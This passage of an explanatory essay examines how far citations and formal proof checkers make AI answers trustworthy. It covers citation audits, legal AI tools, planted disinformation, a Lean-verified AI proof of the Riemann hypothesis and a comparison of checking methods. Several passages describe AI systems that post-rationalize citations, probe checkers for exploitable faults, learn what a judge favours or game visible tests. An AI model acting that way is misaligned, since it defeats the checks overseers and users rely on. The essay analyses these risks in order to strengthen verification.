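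These rates may be too low. The software compared each claim with each cited page separately, so a sentence that correctly combined two pages could fail on both. It also assumed that a link at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it. Other audits of such agents give higher figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that gave 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. The same paper reports that commercial systems make up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cite. Human authors can let invalid references through too. *Is this Citation on Point?* mentions a study that found them in 604 of 56,381 papers at major AI and security venues, or about 1%.

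The largest study of AI assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists graded 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

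These figures don't measure only whether sources supported the claims, because an answer with no links also counted as a sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which may have made Gemini more likely to name sources it hadn't used. For example, one answer it gave the American broadcaster NPR named NPR as a source, but none of the 11 links led there. The graders knew their own reporting well, but they had an interest in how AI companies use it. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier round to 37% in this one.

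Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, later asked seven chatbots for the day's top Quebec news every day for a month. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, the chatbots gave him 839 addresses, of which 311 led to an article. Only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. One person graded the answers to one kind of request, but that request explicitly asked for each article's exact address.

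**Law.** *Hallucination-Free?* tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or its source didn't support it. Each company's tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time, although the companies had advertised them as avoiding the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives the range across the tools as 17% to 33%, and cites an earlier study in which general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time.

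A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a legal AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that doesn't contain what the tool attributes to it. Even a case that does contain it may not support the claim, because support in law also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the status of the source, as *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out.

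Lawyers make mistakes too, so the tools could still be an improvement. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist products with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal questions. Its report, *VLAIR*, gave half the marks for accuracy and scored support from legal authorities separately. Law firms and academics graded the answers blind, and LawNext (2025) reports that the AI products were more accurate than the lawyers. The comparison didn't include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools.

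Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They could check 12,175 cited statements in the resulting summaries, and used a small model trained for this task to classify 47.1% as supported. The model was stricter than people, so they corrected for its errors and estimated 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). A further fifth of all the statements were factual claims with no citation.

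This is much worse than the 89% that Xu and colleagues found for the same Google feature, or the almost 95% they found in their small health category of 74 summaries. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their own questions were harder and their grader stricter. I think it may matter as much that Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the summary, usually about eight, whereas Agnoli and colleagues seem to have looked only at the pages attached to the statement. A reader who clicks the link next to a sentence is also checking only the pages attached to it.

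### Whether the answer rested on its sources

Agnoli and colleagues found practically no relationship between how well a medical summary's statements were supported and how accurate the summary was, though the two should be related if citations make answers more reliable. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries using criteria that physicians had written for each question. Summaries without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

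One possible explanation is that the model answers from what it learned in training and the system then finds pages to match. Another is that the pages are poor guides to what physicians want. The study can't separate these explanations, but other work suggests that the first is realistic. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model also relied on the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful, which they call *post-rationalization*.

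Faithfulness is hard to test from outside. One test is to remove the cited page and ask again. If the answer changes, the page probably mattered, but if it stays the same, the model may have ignored the page or may have used it while already knowing the answer.

An AI that answers first and then searches for pages that agree will often find them even when its claim is false. How the AI got its answer doesn't matter to a reader who opens the page and finds good evidence there. But suppose the reader knows only that a supporting page exists, 10% of the AI's claims are wrong, and the search finds such a page for 95% of the right claims and 60% of the wrong ones. By the formula for accepted outputs, a claim with a supporting citation still has a 6.6% chance of being wrong. The citations remove only about a third of the risk, even though each one is real and supports its sentence. The reader would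 learn more from a search for pages that disagree.

### The source as the next link

A reader who has confirmed that a page supports the claim still needs a reason to trust the page. The EBU study traced one claim, about Elon Musk, back through its sources. Gemini attributed it to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*.

Sometimes the source an AI cites was itself written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages they could read. It classed about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot. In tests, the detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified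 as AI-written. If it misses the same share of other AI-written pages, the true figure is about 23%.

When a model cites an AI-written page, it may have learned the claim from the same text as the model that wrote the page. In that case, even if the page is accurate, the citation shows only that both models produce the same claim.

People also copy one another. Scholars repeated the spinach story for decades, often citing someone else who had repeated it. A reader who finds the same claim on three news sites may be reading one agency report three times. As with checkers, agreement is weaker evidence when the errors aren't independent. AI search may add to the problem by relying on few outlets. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports an IPPR analysis of more than 2,500 links, which found that, on average, 34% of each tool's citations to journalism went to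 a single outlet.

Whether AI search picks worse sources than ordinary search depends on which ordinary results it is compared with. Xu and colleagues found that Google's summaries cited more credible sites than the first page of results as a whole, where half the results came from social media and similar platforms. The sites cited were slightly less credible than the top three results. Agnoli and colleagues compared health summaries with the top five results and found small differences in favour of ordinary search. Better sources wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Xu and colleagues found little connection between source quality and how faithfully the summaries reported the sources.

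Some people publish pages mainly so that AI systems will find and repeat them. Much of this is marketing, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) surveys the research on it. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish AI-written "best" lists that rank themselves first. Governments and their supporters have similar motives. In the EBU study, Czech Radio's journalists found that ChatGPT and Copilot cited a site that Czech military intelligence had designated as spreading Russian disinformation.

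Researchers disagree about how often such material appears in chatbots' answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network, usually with a warning. They attributed these cases mainly to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sites have published little, so a search returns whatever else is available.

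The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network had spread, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true, so its 33% doesn't measure how often an ordinary question gets a planted answer. The 5% comes from a small set of questions, so it isn't a general rate either. Both results are consistent with planted material being a minor problem on well-covered topics but a serious one on obscure claims, where readers also have the fewest other sources to compare.

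### Who opens the link

Few people open the sources cited in an AI answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The summaries cause at least some of this difference, since Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which they reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. ChatGPT's users may check sources more often, although they may also overestimate how often they do. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four say they click through to links.

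Many searches, such as looking up a film's running time, are too trivial to need checking. But there is more worrying evidence that people trust citations they haven't read. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones.

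Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed that the citations were bad, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check. The effect of random citations is easier to interpret because the researchers chose which citations to show. That effect gives developers a reason to add links whether or not the links support the answers. A Finnish broadcaster in the EBU study called such links "ceremonial citations".

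### When a citation is a good reason

Readers can realistically check a citation when it points to a short passage. Ukrainian journalists in the EBU study complained about links to front pages and topic pages, where it was almost impossible to find the evidence. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic offers developers a tool that returns the exact passage behind each citation. The sentences around that passage are still worth reading because they may change its meaning.

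She also needs a source that someone is accountable for. The journal that published Hamblin's article was respectable, but he gave no evidence for the spinach story, so the journal's reputation did little to support it. A food database that explains how its staff measured iron is a better source, because other people can repeat the measurement and report a mistake.

The regress is shortest when the document itself settles the claim. For example, a court's judgment settles what the court wrote, provided that the reader's copy is authentic and complete. But a paper on whether a drug damages the liver is only someone's report about the world, and that report must also be based on good reasons.

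In the end, a person has to check the sources, but she doesn't have to open every link to find out whether a report is careless. If 4 of its 20 citations are bad and she opens 5 at random, she has a 72% chance of finding at least one bad one. If she intends to act on a claim, she should open the link cited for it.

Law meets the first two conditions unusually well, since lawyers can cite a judgment down to the page and courts vouch for what they publish. Opposing lawyers also have a motive to check each other's citations. AI can help them, but it still raises many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but its combined score for precision and recall was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

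*Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of the increase may reflect wider use of AI and more people looking for mistakes. The paper also describes a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted to putting legal propositions from Westlaw's AI tool into court filings without checking them. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, which would make a particular person responsible for checking each source.

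## When checking is safer than trusting the AI directly

Someone who accepts an AI's answer unchecked has to trust only the AI. If she has a tool check the answer, she has to trust the tool's code, the specification, the compiler, the computer and whoever reports the result. Checking can still be safer if all of these are dependable and the AI is not.

### Many strong links against one weak one

Picture the things she relies on as links in a chain, and suppose that link i has a chance eᵢ of failing in a way that lets a wrong answer through. The chain fails only if at least one link does, so

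P(the chain fails) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If each of the ten links in a verification chain fails 0.1% of the time, the chain fails at most 1% of the time. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time is only one link, but it is at least twenty times as likely to fail as the whole chain. The 1% bound is the sum of the ten failure rates, and it holds even if the failures aren't independent. If two links fail together, the sum counts that case twice, so the true rate is lower.

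The chain is at least as likely to fail as its weakest link. If nine links each have a 0.1% chance of failing and the tenth has a 5% chance, the chain has between a 5% and a 5.9% chance of failing. Making the nine strong links perfect would reduce that by less than one percentage point, while halving the weak link's chance of failing would reduce it by about two and a half. For someone still unsure what the theorem means, resolving that would therefore reduce the risk more than adding a fourth proof kernel.

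People seldom know these failure rates. A strong link fails so rarely that its rate is hard to measure. By the 3/n rule for random tests, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. Some links, such as whether a particular definition is right, come up only once and can't be tested repeatedly, so a figure of 0.1% for such a link is an expert's judgment of how likely it is to be wrong.

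The figures also change with the AI, so a kernel's record with honest authors is a poor guide to how it will perform against a system trained to get proofs accepted. The list of links may be incomplete too. Before August 2026, few people would have thought that a theorem in Lean depended on the size of a counter in Lean's memory manager.

Often the user has to compare checking with trusting the AI directly without numbers, by asking what would have to go wrong in each case. The Riemann proof is the most complete example so far.

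### The Riemann proof under four criteria

Without checks, there was little reason to believe Alpöge and Claude's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge is a serious number theorist, but he admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. He warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. His employer, Anthropic, also stood to gain, since he announced the proof the day after its stock-market debut, though he rejects a cynical reading of the timing.

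He released a Lean archive in which volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof under four criteria that Buzzard had posed as questions the week before the release.

The statement has to be correct. Alpöge used the one already in Mathlib, which in ordinary notation is:

for every complex number s: if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

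Here ζ is Riemann's zeta function, and the negative even numbers are zeros that were already known. ζ has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal statement the year before. The timeline in Alpöge's note starts on 6 October 2026, so nobody wrote the statement to suit this proof.

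A short statement can still hide a bad definition. González (2025) announced on Lean's forum, in *MENTA v6*, a formal result equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later another user, Michael Rothgang, quoted a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, a stand-in for the real one, so whatever Lean had accepted was about the stand-in.

Volunteers had a good way to rule this out for Alpöge's theorem. They combined it with an existing formal proof to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis:

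σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n), for every whole number n above 5,040

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and e^γ is a constant, about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the right side is about 39,878. The inequality contains no complex numbers or zeta function, so anyone can try it with a calculator. If a slip in Mathlib's definitions had made the Riemann hypothesis easier to prove, it would be very surprising if the easier version still implied Robin's inequality.

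The library also has to compile. Dozens of people built it and got the same export, the plain file of proof steps that the kernels read. Maier summarises further checks that Andrew Sutherland documented on a public page. The Mathlib files in the archive matched the official ones byte for byte, and a build in a sandbox with no network access gave the same export as the original build.

A clean build is weak evidence of a correct proof. Trail of Bits' screenshot of its joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had Lean's blue checkmarks. The builds do show that the exported file comes from the code Alpöge published. Someone who cares only about whether the hypothesis is true could skip the builds, because a valid proof in the exported file is valid wherever it came from.

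The code must compile and prove the right statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche each confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement, so a reader doesn't need to read nearly all of the code to check what it proves. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof, and that the rest builds tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. If a definition in those tools differs from its usual mathematical meaning, the theorem is still true, because its statement doesn't use that definition.

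Finally, the proof has to be valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers accepted the export. Maier also names nanoda and lean4lean, and ITHome adds a kernel written in C# and another in Java. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Checks that were still running

According to Maier, on the morning of 22 November Lean's default kernel and a version called "paranoid" had not produced a result for the full export. Neither had the kernel stages of comparator's run on the main proof, which Buzzard was waiting for. This seems to conflict with the previous day's joint statement, which had already listed the official kernel. The two accounts may refer to different runs, since Maier also reports that Lean's own checker had replayed every module and accepted them all. The combined proof of Robin's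 inequality had also passed a full comparator run. Since that proof has to include the Riemann proof it builds on, the run seems to have covered both.

Maier mentions that parts of the code skip Lean's usual front-end checks, which deserved suspicion because the kernels were the only safeguard there. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got its bad definition into Lean the same way. Skipping those checks is legitimate and saves time on a large proof, but it is a good reason to use several kernels.

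The checks cover less than some headlines suggested. Alpöge's claim about the generalised Riemann hypothesis covers only Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Mathematicians often use the same name for a hypothesis about much broader families of functions.

### Developments after the joint statement

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted on 23 November he had been joking about a written version of more than 250,000 pages. He apologised for the confusion this caused. None of the checks had relied on that document.

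Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter proofs of the same theorems, again written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. ITHome reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Once Mathlib is built, the compact version compiles in one or two hours on a 12-core machine with 24 gigabytes of memory, which lets many more people repeat the check. Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own checks on 26 November without finding an error.

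People can still check the proof much better than they can understand it. Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, and two other projects have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. But Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did much of the work on these expositions and that nobody has independently reviewed them in full. It mentions some complaints about terminology and technical details, but no substantiated error that would invalidate the proof.

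Others object to the proof without disputing the theorem. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who doesn't think the proof is mathematics and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. That is a fair complaint from someone who values the process of doing mathematics, but the proof still establishes the theorem.

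On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the result to a wider family of functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles but found that it uses three extra axioms, which stand for theorems from the literature. Somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems.

The Clay Mathematics Institute requires that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. These rules rely on the social process that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described. In December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof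 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that any award will come only after formal verification is complete. The institute's hesitation is therefore weak evidence against the theorem, especially since part of the difficulty is deciding who deserves credit for an AI's work.

### What a sceptic has to suppose

Someone who thinks the proof is wrong has to believe at least one of the following:

- Mathlib's statement is not the Riemann hypothesis, although specialists have read it and it leads to Robin's inequality.
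- One false proof got past every kernel, despite their different authors and programming languages. Con-leche's correctness proof would then have to be wrong as well, or the program that ran would have to differ from the program in that proof.
- The exporter, which produced the file that all the kernels read, changed the meaning of the statement in a way that both comparison tools missed.
- Set theory contains a contradiction and the proof exploits it.
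- The many people who reported these results made the same mistake, lied, or used computers that failed in the same way.

If the sceptic blames a trick hidden in the code, she also has to explain how it survived Sernau's rewriting, which cut the code from 17 million lines to 76,000 and replaced some of the arguments. Claude wrote both versions, so it could in principle have kept the trick, but the shorter version has much less room to hide one.

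How much this should persuade a doubter depends on how likely a false proof would be to pass all the checks. If she initially gave the claim a 1% chance of being right, and a correct proof would certainly pass, then a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false proof passing should leave her about 99.9% confident in the proof. A 1 in 100 chance should leave her only about 50% confident. The soundness bugs of 2026 are a reason to move towards the 1 in 100 figure, but that figure seems much too high given how many kernels accepted the proof, after a summer in which people had attacked and repaired several of them.

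### Five ways of checking compared

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case because it has a famous one-line statement and a large community spent a day and a lot of computing time on it. The table compares a formal proof of this kind with four other kinds of checked output.

| What the user receives | What she must trust | Can an AI search for the checker's faults? | What is known of the error rate | Who can repeat the check |
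|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a vetted statement | The statement and its definitions, the logic, the exporter, at least one kernel | Yes, and AI helped find several kernel faults in 2026 | Nobody has measured one; Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness faults in two months | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| Proved program | All of the above, plus the model of the machine and any unproved code | Yes, and the unproved code is the easier target | No general figure; Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems, none in the proved protocols | Anyone with the code and proofs, if she can read the specification |
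| Code that passed tests | The choice of tests, the expected results, the harness | Yes, easily if it can see the tests | Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 11% of accepted SWE-bench patches were wrong | Anyone with the tests, though models can learn public ones |
| Answer with citations | The cited pages, and the match between page and sentence | Yes, by looking for pages that agree | Two studies of Google's summaries found 11% and 43% of statements unsupported; few measure truth | Any reader who can open the page |
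| AI fact-check | The judging model, the evidence it finds, the labels used to measure it | Yes, by learning what the judge likes | The best checker in Huang and colleagues' test accepted 20% of wrong claims | Anyone with access to the same model, until the company changes it |

An AI can search for faults in all five, but some searches are more rewarding than others. Repairing a fault in a kernel protects every user, though such faults are hard to find. Test suites commonly have gaps, but closing one protects only the people who use that suite. A judge's preference for confident prose may be harder to remove than either, because nobody can point to the faulty line of code.

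The rates in the table are not directly comparable because they come from different tasks, and some count unsupported statements instead of false ones. A user also cannot choose freely among the rows, since some questions, such as who won an election, cannot be settled by formal proof. But she can ask how far her checker shares the strengths of the Riemann checks.

### Conditions for trusting the checker

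The specification should be readable, because it is usually the least reliable part of formal work. The user needs to be able to study it, try it on examples and restate it in other terms, as Robin's inequality restates the Riemann hypothesis. This is hard to do with the 5,100 lines of specification in Philipp's project.

A small trusted base helps because a few people can examine all of it. Heavy use also helps, since any user may find and report a fault, but some kinds of use help more than others. A few months of deliberate attacks probably improved Lean's kernel more than years of honest proofs did.

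A checker also helps more if its faults differ from the AI's. Hindustan Times describes models like Claude as "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's checker as "hyper-literal". An invalid step that sounds plausible may get past both the model that wrote it and a second model that reads it, for much the same reason, whereas a proof kernel ignores how the step sounds. AI fact-checkers have faults much like the AI's, even when they use a search engine.

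The checker also has to withstand a search for its faults, because a low measured error rate is not enough when an AI can keep trying and learn from its rejections. The user needs either a checker with no faults the AI can exploit, which a correctness proof is meant to establish, or limits on the number of attempts and on what the AI learns from them.

Outsiders should be able to repeat the check, or else everyone is relying on a company's report about its own product. Repeating it can expose false reports, tampered computers and accidental errors on one machine, but not a fault that every copy of the checker shares. When Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard compiled the 13 million lines himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He had led a rival effort to formalise the theorem since 2024, so he had no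 obvious motive to be lenient.

The most important of these conditions is a correct specification, because if the specification is wrong, meeting the other conditions only makes the user more confident in the wrong claim. A user can compensate for a large trusted base by adding separately written checkers or one that has been proved correct. Resistance to search matters less if no AI has had the chance to practise on the checker.

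A checker that fails several of these conditions may still reduce errors, as fact-checkers do. The user then has less reason to trust it in advance, so she has to measure how often it is wrong on material like hers.

She also shouldn't assume that a rejected claim is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and a fact-checker accepts 92% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones, roughly the rates of the best checker in Huang and colleagues' test. Out of 1,000 claims, it rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones and about 79 of the 990 right ones, so about nine in ten rejected claims are right. The checker helps her if she treats each rejection as a reason to look again, but if she believes the opposite of whatever it rejects, she will be wrong more often than if she had trusted the AI.

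### When a pass leaves the user worse off

A checker's acceptance can be correct and still do harm if it makes people less careful than they should be. In his talk, de Moura presented the AI-written compression program lean-zip as proved correct "For every possible input". The theorem is narrower and doesn't cover archives made by strangers.

Suppose a user normally runs AI-written code in a sandbox, which prevents 90% of the damage that a fault could do. She hears that lean-zip has a proof and runs it without one. Let f be the chance that a fault affects her before anyone proves anything, and D the damage it would do outside a sandbox. If the proof halves the chance of a fault, her expected damage changes as follows:

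without the proof, in a sandbox: f × 0.1D = 0.1fD

with the proof, no sandbox: 0.5f × D = 0.5fD

The proof has made the program safer, but her expected damage is five times as high. If she opens archives from strangers, it is closer to ten times as high, because the proof did not make the code that reads archives any safer, and Gopinathan found a way to crash the program there.

Lean checked the proof correctly, and the theorem is true. The user was worse off because she gave up a sandbox that reduced the damage from a fault tenfold in exchange for a proof that at most halved the chance of one. Giving up the sandbox would have been justified only if the proof had made a fault that could harm her at least ten times less likely.
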